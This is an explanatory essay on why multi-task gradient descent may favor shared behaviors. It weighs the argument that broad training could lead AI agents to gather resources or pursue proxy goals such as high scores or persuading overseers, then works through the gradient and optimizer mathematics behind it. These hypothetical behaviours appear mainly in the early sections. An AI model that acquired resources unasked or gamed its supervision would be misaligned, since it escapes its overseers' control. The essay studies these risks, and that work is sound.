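# Why gradient descent favors behaviors that pay off across many training tasks

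## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and software agents. It changes the numbers inside a network in small steps, each of which slightly reduces the network's errors, at least on the current examples. Developers usually train a large network on many kinds of task, such as mathematics problems, programming exercises, office work and conversations, and the same set of numbers has to work for all of them.

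When training mixes many kinds of problems, a habit that improves results on nearly all of them is strengthened almost every time, while a habit that helps with only one kind is strengthened only when that kind comes up. Some writers on the risks of AI argue that training on many tasks should therefore teach a system to gather resources and keep its options open, since both help with most things an agent might have to do. These general habits might even become ends that the system pursues when no task calls for them. If these writers are right, a system could end up collecting money or computing power without anyone having asked for it.

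### Networks, rewards and tasks

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its input is a list of numbers that may encode a sentence or a picture of a screen. The network multiplies and adds these with its own stored numbers, called weights, to produce output numbers, which another program converts into a word or a mouse click. Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. Training begins with more or less random weights and a loss, a single number that is higher when the outputs are worse.

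The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a small distance the other way:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L(w) for its gradient at the current weights, and η for a small number that sets the length of the step. Gradient descent repeats this step, usually with a new small batch of examples each time. The rule is local, meaning that it uses only the slope at the current weights and does not take into account where the weights will be many steps later.

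A network that chooses an agent's actions is called a policy. It takes in what the agent has observed so far and outputs a probability for each available action. Developers often have no correct action to compare the policy's choice with, so they use reinforcement learning, in which the policy attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. The score is called the reward, and the grader may be a program, a second network or a person. The paper *ECHO* (2026) describes this cycle for agents that work by typing commands at a computer. The agent edits files, runs tests, reads the errors and sends further commands until a verifier marks the attempt as a success or failure.

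A single score may therefore cover hundreds of actions. The simplest methods make every action in a high-scoring attempt somewhat more probable and every action in a low-scoring attempt somewhat less probable, whether or not the action affected the score. Over many attempts, these updates tend to cancel for actions that accompany success only by chance, because the same actions also appear in failures. The net effect is to make the actions that are consistently associated with success more probable.

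Suppose an agent trains on ten computer tasks, such as finding a bug in a small program, renaming a folder of photographs, and exporting a picture from an unfamiliar drawing program. Its early attempts are partly random. Sometimes it looks around first, by listing the folder's contents, opening the relevant file or reading the screen, and sometimes it acts right away. Looking around raises its chance of success on all ten tasks, while knowing which menu contains the drawing program's export command helps with only one. If each task comes up once in a round of training, gradient descent can push the weights behind looking around in roughly the same direction ten times, but it pushes the weights that store the menu fact only once.

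The task gradient is the change to the weights that would most quickly improve performance on one task. The agent has ten task gradients, one for each task, and they would change its tendency to look around in largely the same way. A shared subroutine is a part of the network's computation that serves many training tasks. A task-specific subroutine serves one task or a few, as the menu fact does. Looking around is also an instrumental behavior, which means it is useful for achieving many different ends.

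### How instrumental convergence became a claim about training

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a philosophy paper about intelligent agents in general, states the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of situations and final goals (what the agent pursues for its own sake), so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and resources. For example, an agent whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi would benefit from having more computers and staying switched on.

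Bostrom qualified the thesis in ways that later retellings often omit. In his account, information that will never affect an agent's decisions has no value to it. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and one without an easy way to gather resources may waste effort trying. So even in Bostrom's account, the value of a means depends on the situation, and some training tasks might well reward gathering information while others reward doing the task directly.

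Bostrom's agent arrives at these behaviors by reasoning, which is the point that matters most for the later argument. The more intelligent the agent is, the more likely it is to recognize that resources would help, and so to seek them. For this reason, Bostrom disliked the word "drive", which Stephen Omohundro had used in earlier papers on the same idea. Most people in modern societies have good reason to file a tax return, since filing avoids trouble that would interfere with many of their other aims, but no one would say they have a drive to do it.

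The thesis also leaves a gap between what is useful to agents and what they will do. Thorstad (2026) separates the two in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help with many of a person's goals, but that doesn't mean the person would rob a bank if sure of getting away with it, because the person cares about other things as well. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works through a formal version of the claim about power and concludes that it contains some truth but may predict little.

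Bostrom's thesis was about the goals that an agent could have, but a training process does not draw goals at random from that space. In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo tried to close part of this gap by restating the thesis in terms of training environments. He proposed that a wide range of the environments in which people could train an advanced AI would lead to behavior directed at certain convergent goals. Training might produce an agent that has resources, knowledge, or its own survival as a final goal, or one that has some other final goal and works out that resources would help achieve it.

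A trained agent can come to seek resources because it notices that they are useful for its goals, which is Bostrom's argument applied to an agent produced by training. It can also come to seek them without ever noticing this, if weights that make it seek resources score better in training than weights that don't, and gradient descent finds them. Ngo compared this second route to the way humans came to have similar final goals. A habit learned this way is a drive in the sense that Bostrom had set aside.

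Ngo limited the claim in two ways. Agents that train where self-improvement is impossible will not acquire it as a final goal. And because gradient descent searches locally, it does not directly reinforce a strategy that the agent almost never tries, such as tampering with its own reward, even if that strategy would earn a high reward. Similarly, if none of the ten-task agent's tasks lets it acquire anything it can use later, its training does not reward hoarding.

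Ngo introduced the emphasis on breadth in August 2022, arguing that the goals which generalize best are those that training reinforces across many environments. Three kinds of goal fit that description: goals the developers intended, such as following instructions; goals tied to the supervision itself, such as getting a high score or convincing the person who checks the work; and goals that are useful almost everywhere, of which gathering resources is the standard example. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) states the underlying rule that, other things equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes with reward. The match need not be perfect, since a policy might learn the goal together with narrow exceptions for the few cases where it does not lead to reward.

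The most relevant passage in that paper concerns spurious correlations, which are features of training that happen to accompany reward but aren't what the developers meant to reward. In an experiment that Ngo and colleagues cite from earlier work, an agent earned reward by opening boxes and needed a key for each one. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so picking up every key was always sensible. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. A wider range of tasks would remove many such correlations, since an agent that also trained with spare keys would learn to stop collecting them. But many real tasks require resources, so Ngo and colleagues suggest that training might keep reinforcing resource acquisition however many tasks developers add.

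They add in an endnote that it is no coincidence that acquiring resources also appears on lists like Bostrom's. Goals that contribute to reward on many training tasks will probably be useful after training for roughly the same reasons. If so, the usual remedy for bad generalization removes harmless quirks but leaves the habit of acquiring resources, which people have most reason to worry about. For this step, the passage offers an analogy to humans, who evolved a desire for social approval because approval went with having descendants. It offers no experiment in which an agent learned to want resources for their own sake.

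Thorstad argues the opposite, that as systems encounter a broader range of environments, their goals can go wrong in fewer ways, much as happens with people. An agent that has seen only keys and chests may come to hoard keys, but a model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is less likely to. Thorstad's evidence includes a conversation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rejected hoarding keys as counterproductive. This is weak evidence, because a model can reject a habit in conversation and still have it. Both sides expect variety to weed out accidental correlations with reward, but they disagree about a correlation that survives variety because it isn't accidental.

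*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a background paper to the AI 2027 scenario, sets out both cases for an imagined system, Agent-3. Its training ranges from video games and mathematics puzzles to records of AI research, and automated graders do almost all of the scoring. Learning important things is often useful, so Agent-3 might develop something like curiosity. Accumulating resources is often useful, so it might develop a drive to accumulate. Highly repetitive situations are often traps, so it might even develop a form of boredom.

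Kokotajlo's main reply is that the intended goals would also earn high reward in training, as would the written rules that developers train toward, so it is unclear why the network would not learn one of those instead. Convergent goals are also only a small, fairly specific subset of the things that might correlate with reward. For example, a system whose training includes thousands of computer games might simply learn the goal of making score counters go up.

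Three forecasters estimated the probability that such goals would feature prominently in a true account of what Agent-3 does. Two said 50% and one said 80%. Those figures cover both convergent goals and every other stand-in for reward, including the score counter, so the forecast has no separate number for a drive toward resources. The same forecasters gave probabilities of 70%, 40% and 50% that a distorted version of what the developers wrote or intended would feature prominently. The answers can sum to more than 100% because several goals may feature at once. The forecasters describe themselves as extremely uncertain, and measurements of real systems do not yet settle much. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) found that the rate of instrumental reasoning in one model's answers rose from 25% to 46% and then fell to 12% during training.

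### Five premises

The inference from "looking around gets ten pushes and the menu fact gets one" to "the agent will gather resources wherever it finds itself" needs at least five premises, and someone could accept the early ones and reject the rest.

1. Updates add up over tasks, so a behavior that helps on many tasks gets a larger total push than one that helps on a single task.
2. Networks build shared subroutines and keep them.
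3. Some instrumental behaviors raise reward on most training tasks.
4. More varied training frees these behaviors from the particular contexts in which the agent learned them.
5. What carries over to new situations is an inclination to behave in this way, and not only the ability.

The premise about adding up is close to plain arithmetic, but it assumes that the pushes point the same way and are similar in size. If the bug-finding task rewards reading a whole file carefully and the photograph task has a tight time limit, their pushes on looking around may partly cancel. The drawing task could also produce a far larger gradient than the other nine. If cases like these are typical, being useful across many tasks gives a behavior very little advantage, and anyone who wants to predict an agent's habits should study the few tasks that dominate its training.

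Pushes also have to land on the same weights. A network could learn a separate routine for looking around in each of ten tasks, and each routine would then get only one push, as the menu fact does. The agent would still look around on those ten tasks, but it would have no common routine to use on an eleventh. There is reason to expect sharing, because a route used by every task may learn faster than its rivals and leave them little error to correct (a pathway race). The shared route may not last, though, since later training can overwrite it or wear it down.

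Whether instrumental behavior is useful depends more on the tasks than on the network. Looking around helps whenever the agent starts without information it needs. Collecting resources is much less clearly useful, because most of the ten tasks have nothing to collect, and when the agent has a limited number of steps, collecting things wastes them. Mathematical work on POWER, a measure of how well an optimal agent can do from a given state on average over many reward functions, is relevant here, but an average over imaginable rewards may not resemble an average over the tasks developers write. The premise could easily hold for information and fail for resources. Broad training would then produce agents that seek information but give no particular reason to expect agents that seek resources, which is a much less alarming conclusion than the usual one.

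Training can vary in two ways that are easy to confuse. Task diversity is how many objectives training contains and how much they differ, while environment diversity is how many different worlds, tools and rules it contains. Training on ten objectives on one computer might teach the agent to type the same listing command at the start of every job. This is a heuristic, a learned rule that maps a kind of situation to a kind of action without predicting the outcome, and it fails on a machine without that command. Training on ten computers with different software would favor a more abstract rule, closer to "find out what is here before changing it".

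Such abstraction does happen. Ngo and colleagues cite InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French as well. It is less certain how far agents abstract in this way. According to *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), it remains unclear how this sort of training generalizes across domains, and what matters beyond covering more kinds of task. If variety does not make habits carry over to new contexts, broad training produces many narrow habits, most of which will go unused in a new setting. Variety might also teach the agent to look around in unfamiliar places but not in familiar ones. That would be good generalization, but it would weaken the case for a blanket habit.

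The last premise depends on the difference between competence and a goal. Competence is the ability to bring about an outcome when it is needed. A goal, as used here, is an outcome that a policy tends to bring about across situations, including ones where training never rewarded it. Ngo and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the policy must select its behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to outcomes the policy favors. Under the looser definition, a habit that involves no prediction can count if it produces the outcome reliably enough. An agent that can earn money, but does so only when a task requires it, has the competence without the goal.

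Broad training might produce that, because most language-model agents are goal-conditioned policies, meaning they read the goal from an input, such as an instruction, and act accordingly. *EVOKE* (2026), which presents a training method for such agents, separates an action's effect from its value. Opening a folder has the same effect whatever the agent is trying to achieve, but its value depends on the instruction. Training on ten tasks with ten instructions could therefore teach an agent a lot about effects that applies across the tasks, while leaving it to work out the values from each instruction.

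There is some evidence that the separation is imperfect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers put an agent into small grid worlds. The agent reliably handled the key and the door when a locked door blocked its way. When the researchers removed the door, so the key had no function, the key still systematically influenced what the agent did. They conjecture that the model had absorbed an association between keys and progress in games from its training data, and that the goal in its instructions did not always override it. If so, reward summed over many tasks need not have played any part in the key's influence.

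If the other four premises hold but the last one fails, they explain only why broadly trained agents are so capable. Ngo's first route, on which training makes resources a final goal, would then be closed. The second would stay open, since an agent with some other large-scale goal needs only the competence and enough reasoning to see that resources would help. Even if an inclination does carry over, it may be weak. Thorstad points out that most people pursue money to some extent but very few pursue control over humanity, so an argument for catastrophe has to establish how strong the inclination is, as well as that it exists.

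## How one training step adds up the gradients of many tasks

When one network trains on K tasks, its loss is the average of the losses on the separate tasks, with common tasks counting for more. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the combined update points along

g = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + p_K g_K

Here g_k is the gradient of task k, and p_k is the share of training examples that come from it. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum for batches that mix all the tasks. A developer can also fill each batch with examples from a single task, chosen at random or in rotation. The sum then describes the average over many steps instead of any one step. Li and colleagues found that mixed batches generally work better for language models. The difference between mixed and single-task batches matters a lot for the objection from Adam below.

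Suppose one weight makes the ten-task agent more likely to look around, a second stores a fact about the buggy program, and a third stores the menu fact. The gradients for these weights might be (1, 1, 0) on the task of finding the bug and (1, 0, 1) on the task of exporting the picture. If the two tasks are equally common, the average gradient is (1, ½, ½), so the shared weight moves twice as far as the other two. With ten tasks, the average is still 1 for the shared weight but 1/10 for each task-specific weight, which is the K-fold advantage assumed in the argument, with K = 10.

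The shared weight's advantage depends on the tasks' gradients pushing it in the same direction. Suppose the picture task has a tight time limit, so that looking around hurts performance and the task's gradient is (−1, 0, 1). The average gradient is now (0, ½, ½), so the step moves both task-specific weights but not the shared one.

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) uses the same arithmetic to address why neural networks large enough to memorize random labels still learn general patterns when the labels are real. Chatterjee considers two training examples, each of which the network can fit in two equally good ways, one specific to that example and one common to both. The sum of the two gradients contains each specific part once and the common part twice, so the common solution grows faster.

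To test this, Chatterjee trained a small network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits after shuffling some of the labels. Correctly labeled images have more in common, so their gradients should reinforce each other more, and the network did learn them faster than the mislabeled ones. In a second experiment, Chatterjee clipped the most extreme of the hundred gradients that each weight received in a batch. With two or more clipped at each end, training accuracy never rose above the share of labels that were correct, meaning the network had largely stopped memorizing the wrong labels. This is decent evidence that support from many examples matters, but the experiments used plain gradient descent and tested agreement between single images rather than between tasks.

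### Agreement and conflict between tasks

Researchers measure agreement by the cosine of the angle between two task gradients:

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 when they are opposite. The gradients are aligned if the cosine is positive and in conflict if it is negative. In the example, the cosine between the bug and picture tasks' gradients is ½ without the time limit and −½ with it.

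*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced PCGrad, a method for handling conflicting gradients. When two task gradients have a negative cosine, PCGrad removes the part of each that points against the other. It leaves aligned gradients unchanged. In the example with the time limit, the gradients become (½, 1, ½) and (−½, ½, 1), which average to (0, ¾, ¾). The two tasks no longer undo each other's progress, but they still push the weight for looking around equally in opposite directions, so the weight does not move and PCGrad cannot make looking around a shared habit.

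Conflict seems to be less common in large language models than this line of work assumed. Li and colleagues tracked cosines between task gradients in a model with a billion weights trained on six languages, and in a somewhat smaller one trained on six kinds of English text. The cosines started high and fell over training, but they seldom dropped below −0.1 between languages and stayed mostly positive between kinds of English text. PCGrad performed about as well as simply mixing the data, since there was little conflict to remove. *MTV* (2026) reports average cosines between 0.14 and 0.27 in a vision network trained on several objectives at once, with conflict in 16% to 24% of batches.

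Gradients with cosines of this size reinforce each other much less than gradients that agree completely. For a small step, the loss falls in proportion to the squared length of the combined gradient. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that when m gradients of equal length agree completely, the loss falls m times as fast as when they are orthogonal. For ten tasks, that is ten times as fast, but if every pair had a cosine of 0.2, the loss would fall only 2.8 times as fast as in the orthogonal case.

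A low cosine between task gradients doesn't refute the claim about shared weights. Suppose the gradients of ten tasks each have one component in common and four private components of the same size. Any two of them have a cosine of only 0.2, but the common component still adds up across all ten. A low cosine over the whole network means that shared components make up a modest part of each task's gradient. It doesn't show whether the gradients agree on the weights behind a particular habit.

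Differences in gradient length may be a bigger problem than differences in direction. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) compared gradients in networks that process images and found no consistent evidence that two tasks conflict more than two images do within a single task. The tasks differed instead in the length of their gradients, so one task with a long gradient, like the drawing task, could well outweigh the other nine.

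A fall in performance on one task does not show that its gradient conflicts with those of other tasks. *UniSTEM* (2026) reports that a model for electron-microscope images got worse at one task during training and later recovered. The paper found no statistically significant gradient conflict with that task at the four checkpoints after training had mixed the tasks. The fall and recovery matched changes in the training data more closely.

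Tasks that require different answers can still train a network to compute the same features. *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2023) studies yes-or-no tasks that all depend on the same few features of the input. Two inputs that differ in these features get the same answer on half of the possible tasks and different answers on the other half. Each task has its own output layer, which adjusts first, and the paper proves that the shared layer then learns the common features, with an error that shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Training on one random task does not guarantee this. So the cancellation in the time-limit example applies to a weight that has the same effect in every task, and a network that can distinguish its tasks can avoid it.

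### Common skills first

If widely useful parts of a network get larger gradient updates, the network should learn them earlier. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory on this order. It assumes that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, or quanta, and that the network learns them in order of how often they are needed to predict the training data. A few skills are needed constantly, but most are needed rarely. If these frequencies follow a power law, the loss also falls as a power law as networks and datasets grow, which is what researchers observe. Michaud and colleagues also used gradients to sort a language model's predictions into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly fit the theory.

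On this account, the ten-task agent learns to look around long before it learns the menu fact. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which builds on the quantization model, assumes that a model must see a minimum amount of distinct text that uses a skill to learn it, and that rereading the same text does not count. Under that assumption, the model might never learn a skill that only one rare task uses, however long training continues.

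Frequency could produce this order, but so could dependence between skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites other work in which language models learn component skills before the composite skills that rely on them. Looking around is common and is the first step in many longer procedures, so if an agent learned it early, either frequency or dependence could explain why.

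### What changes in reinforcement learning

In supervised training, every task supplies a gradient toward the behavior it needs, but reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the agent actually tries. Suppose the agent looks around first with probability q and otherwise acts at once, and that its success rates after the two choices are s_look and s_act. Suppose also that one adjustable number sets q through the usual S-shaped curve. The average gradient on that number, called the policy gradient, is

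q(1 − q)(s_look − s_act)

The factor q(1 − q) is ¼ when the agent has a 50% probability of looking around, but only about 0.01 when that probability is 1% or 99%. So a habit gets little reinforcement when it is rare or nearly universal, no matter how useful it is.

Most methods also subtract a baseline from the reward, so that they credit an attempt only for doing better than expected. Many developers of reasoning models use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which gets its baseline by making several attempts at the same task. Each attempt receives an advantage:

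advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO takes the gradient that would make each attempt more probable, multiplies it by that attempt's advantage, and averages the results over the group. If two of four attempts at the bug succeed, the successes have an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. If all four began by looking around, the two upward pushes on that choice cancel the two downward ones. If only three did and the fourth acted immediately and failed, the net push favors looking around. When all four succeed or all four fail, the group contributes nothing to the gradient.

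Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so any part of the gradient that all the attempts share cancels out. The cancellation is exact only for choices that the attempts make in the same situation, and their situations usually differ by the later steps. Updates to other behavior can also change a habit indirectly.

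Once the agent looks around in every attempt at all ten tasks, the ten pushes on that choice are all zero, while the menu fact may still separate success from failure. Counting the tasks on which a habit helps therefore overstates its reinforcement, because only those where the agent is still inconsistent about the habit contribute. Useless habits can persist for the same reason. If earlier training left the agent copying every file before it starts, and it does so in every attempt, GRPO can't compare attempts with and without the copying, so it neither strengthens the habit nor removes it.

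Zhu and colleagues also measured how much tasks overlap. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, science, logic and programming, one subject at a time. With supervised training, the weight changes for different subjects had cosines of around 0.1 or more, and some pointed in opposite directions. With GRPO, the cosines were around 0.00001. When they trained a separate copy of the model on each subject and added up the changes, leaving out one subject's changes lowered performance on that subject by an average of 7.1 percentage points and slightly improved performance on the others.

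This is the strongest evidence against the simple picture of ten pushes on the same weights, because the pushes here have almost no direction in common. Yet training on one subject with GRPO still raised accuracy on the others by an average of 2.3 points. The model had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, so it may have shown its most general habits in nearly every attempt, in which case GRPO would have filtered them out of the gradient.

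Zhu and colleagues' theory for the low cosines is less convincing than the measurements. They treat what remains after the cancellation as independent random vectors with an average of zero, which are almost always nearly orthogonal in a space with this many dimensions. But if looking around separates successes from failures on two tasks, both gradients include a push toward it, even when the tasks are sampled independently.

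### The objection from Adam

So far the update has been proportional to the gradient. Developers train most language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, which gives each weight its own step size. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. It then moves the weight by

η × m / √v

If the gradient is steady, m/√v has size 1 however small the gradient is, so a steady gradient of 0.1 moves a weight as far as a steady gradient of 1. Adam therefore seems to erase the shared weight's tenfold advantage.

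The size of this effect depends on how the developer builds the batches. Suppose each task produces a gradient of size 1 on every weight it uses, all tasks' gradients on a shared weight point in the same direction, and there is no noise. The shared weight then receives a gradient of size 1 at every step and moves by η, the learning rate.

With one task per batch, a task-specific weight receives a gradient of 1 on one step in K and 0 on the rest. The running average of its gradient, m, is then about 1/K. The running average of its squared gradient, v, is also about 1/K because 1 squared is 1, so m/√v is about 1/√K. This reduces the handicap from K to √K, or from 10 to about 3.2 for ten tasks. When every batch mixes all the tasks equally, the same weight receives a gradient of 1/K on every step. Both m and √v are then 1/K, so their ratio is 1 and the handicap disappears.

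| Training method | Average step of a task-specific weight, relative to a shared one | Handicap with ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1/K | 10 |
| Adam, one task per batch | 1/√K | about 3.2 |
| Adam, all tasks in every batch, no noise | 1 | none |
| Adam, all tasks in every batch, mostly noise | 1/√K | about 3.2 |

Real batches fall between the second and third rows. If a batch contains B examples from randomly chosen tasks, the handicap is √(1 + (K − 1)/B). For a batch of 64 examples, the handicap is about 1.07 with ten tasks and 4.1 with a thousand.

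Noise restores the disadvantage of task-specific weights. When gradients vary between examples by much more than their average, √v mostly measures this noise. A task-specific weight then gets 1/K of the average gradient but 1/√K of the noise, so its step is smaller than a shared weight's by a factor of √K. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) gives a bound on gradients for rare words with the same two parts, a noise term proportional to the word's frequency and a signal term proportional to the frequency squared. Reinforcement learning is probably often in this noisy regime, since one score may cover hundreds of actions.

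The square root also depends on Adam's running average of squared gradients covering more steps than the gap between a task's appearances. The average covers about 1,000 steps at one common setting and about 20 at another. If the gap is longer than that, each appearance moves the weight by a roughly fixed amount, so the handicap grows in proportion to K again.

The weights for rare skills can even settle at the wrong values. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyzes this problem for rare words. Training pushes a rare word's probability up sharply when the word appears and down slightly in between. The large push immediately raises v, the running average of squared gradients, and so shrinks its own step. The small pushes that follow get larger steps as v decays. For RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of gradients, Kar calculates that a word appearing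 at regular intervals ends up with 77% of its proper probability when the gap equals the optimizer's memory, and 3% when the gap is ten times as long. Lowering the learning rate does not help. The same could happen to a task-specific weight that other tasks push slightly the wrong way.

Experiments confirm that Adam narrows the gap. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with plain gradient descent and with Adam. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. They got the same result with images after adding about 10,000 rare classes of five pictures each. They also got it when every step used the whole dataset, so the cause was not simply that small batches often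 miss the rare classes. Raising the learning rate does not help plain gradient descent learn the rare classes, because training on the common classes becomes unstable first.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how long the rarer of two skills takes to learn in a simplified model. With plain gradient descent, the time was inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, as the quantization model assumes. With sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, the rarer skill took at most about twice as long as the common one, however rare it was. With Adam, the time fell between the two. In an actual small network trained with Adam, a skill ten times rarer took only about twice as long.

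Liu and colleagues also found a problem that the table doesn't show. Adam and sign descent rescale each weight separately, but a skill may depend on many weights, and other skills may use the same ones. Suppose looking around requires moving two weights in the direction (1, 1), with strength 10, and the menu fact requires moving them in the direction (1, −1), with strength 1. The combined gradient is (11, 9). Plain gradient descent makes some progress on both, in a ratio of ten to one. Sign descent moves the weights by (1, 1), which improves looking around but not the menu fact. The menu fact starts to improve only once the push toward looking around has nearly vanished. Widely useful skills therefore still come first, in an even stricter order than under plain gradient descent, but the others follow much sooner than their rarity would suggest.

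Adam doesn't balance the tasks' influence on the shared weights, either. Elich and colleagues show that multiplying one task's loss by a constant has no effect under Adam on the parts of a network that only this task uses, because the constant appears in both m and √v and cancels. It doesn't cancel in the shared parts, so a task with large gradients can dominate both running averages there. *AdaTask* (2022) keeps separate averages for each task for this reason. Adam can also undo corrections like gradient surgery. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) points out that a combined direction that conflicts with no task may conflict with one after Adam applies its momentum and rescaling.

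Disagreement between tasks also shrinks a shared weight's step under Adam. If eight of ten tasks push the weight up and two push it down, with one task per batch, m is 0.6 and √v is 1, so the step is proportional to 0.6. The figure for a task-specific weight is 0.32, so the shared weight's lead is less than twofold. Muon, a newer optimizer, also shrinks the lead, by evening out directions across a whole matrix of weights instead of one weight at a time. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that Muon matched Adam on common facts in a question-answering task and learned rare facts substantially faster.

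## Why networks learn shared structure first

Adding up gradients across ten tasks shows how strongly training changes a given weight, but not whether the tasks will come to use the same weights. A single routine for looking around would earn the same reward as ten separate ones, so the loss does not favor either. If gradient descent tends to find the single routine, the explanation has to come from the order in which networks learn.

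The clearest mathematical account of this learning order is for deep linear networks. Ordinary networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Deep linear networks leave this step out, so each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. A single layer with the right weights could compute the same thing as the whole stack, but stacking layers changes how the network learns.

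In the smallest case, the network multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b, and the correct overall multiplier is s. For very small steps, gradient descent gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

The term s − ab is the remaining error. Each weight changes at a rate equal to the error times the other weight. When b is tiny, changing a barely affects the output, so a has a tiny gradient, and vice versa. Learning therefore starts slowly, speeds up as the weights enlarge each other's gradients, and levels off when the error is nearly gone.

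*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) extended these equations to networks with many inputs and outputs. It split the correlations between inputs and outputs into patterns, each with its own strength s. The patterns are the singular vectors of the correlation matrix, and the strengths are its singular values. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights have a suitable form, each pattern follows the two-weight equations independently of the others. The time needed to learn a pattern is roughly ln(s/ε)/s, where ε is the tiny starting value of the product ab, so a pattern twice as strong takes about half as long to learn.

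Suppose two patterns have strengths 2 and 1, and both products start at 0.0001. When the network has learned half of the stronger pattern, it has learned only 1.4% of the weaker one. A one-layer network starting from zero would reach the halfway point for both patterns at the same time. Depth makes the network learn in steps, with long plateaus between sudden improvements.

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations on 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching family tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights stayed close to the predicted curves, and so did a nonlinear network. Saxe and colleagues caution that the nonlinear network's agreement with the formula probably depends on the problem.

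### A shared path against private ones

The same compounding can decide between one shared routine and many private ones. Suppose K tasks are equally frequent and the right answer on each is 1. The network's output on task k is

u² + v_k²

Here u² is a two-layer path that every task uses, with weight u in each layer, and v_k² is a private path that only task k uses. All the weights start at 0.01, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the tasks. The network could solve every task with the shared path alone, with the private paths alone, or with any mixture of the two that adds up to 1.

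The private weights all start equal and receive equal gradients, so a single letter v can stand for all of them. Every task then has the same error, e = 1 − u² − v². All K tasks contribute to the gradient of u, but only one contributes to the gradient of each private weight:

du/dt = 2ue

dv/dt = 2ve/K

In percentage terms, u grows K times as fast as v, whatever the error happens to be. The logarithm of v therefore rises by 1/K as much as the logarithm of u:

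v/0.01 = (u/0.01)^(1/K)

v = 0.01^(1 − 1/K) × u^(1/K)

With two or more tasks, u has to grow about a hundredfold to bring the output close to 1. In the same time, v grows by a factor of only about 100^(1/K), which is 10 for two tasks and 1.6 for ten. Training then stops because no error is left.

In a one-layer version, the output is a + b, where the shared weight a and the private weight b both start at zero. Then a grows at rate e and b at rate e/K, so b is always a/K, and the private weight ends up contributing 1/(K + 1) of the output.

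| Number of tasks | Private share of the output, two layers | Private share, one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | about 1% | 33% |
| 10 | about 0.025% | 9% |

A tenfold difference in push produces a tenfold difference in the result with one layer, but with two layers it produces a tenfold difference in growth rate, which compounds. A third layer widens the gap further. If each path starts with the same tiny output as before, the private share with two tasks falls from 1% to about 0.07%.

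This matters most for tasks the network has not seen. After training on one task, the shared path alone produces half the right answer on a second task with the same target. After training on ten, it produces more than 99.9% of the right answer on an eleventh.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) prove a more general result of the same form for two-layer linear networks whose weights start at a small size ε. When the weights along the strongest pattern have grown to ordinary size, those along the remaining patterns are still only about ε^(1 − r), where r is the second-strongest pattern's strength divided by the strongest's. In the two-path example, the private path grows at 1/K of the shared path's rate, so r = 1/K and the exponent is 1 − 1/K.

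The example depends on plain gradient descent, because an optimizer that moved both weights by equal steps would leave each path with half the output. The example also gives every task the same target. If one task had a slightly different target, the shared path could not remove all of that task's error, and that task's private path would keep growing to supply the difference.

### The neural race reduction

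Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, study this competition in larger networks by adding gates to a deep linear network. Each gate multiplies part of the network by 1 or 0 to switch it on or off for a particular input. Gated networks can compute functions that linear networks can't, such as exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. But when the gates are fixed, the parts that are on are linear, so the mathematics of deep linear networks still applies to each route through the network.

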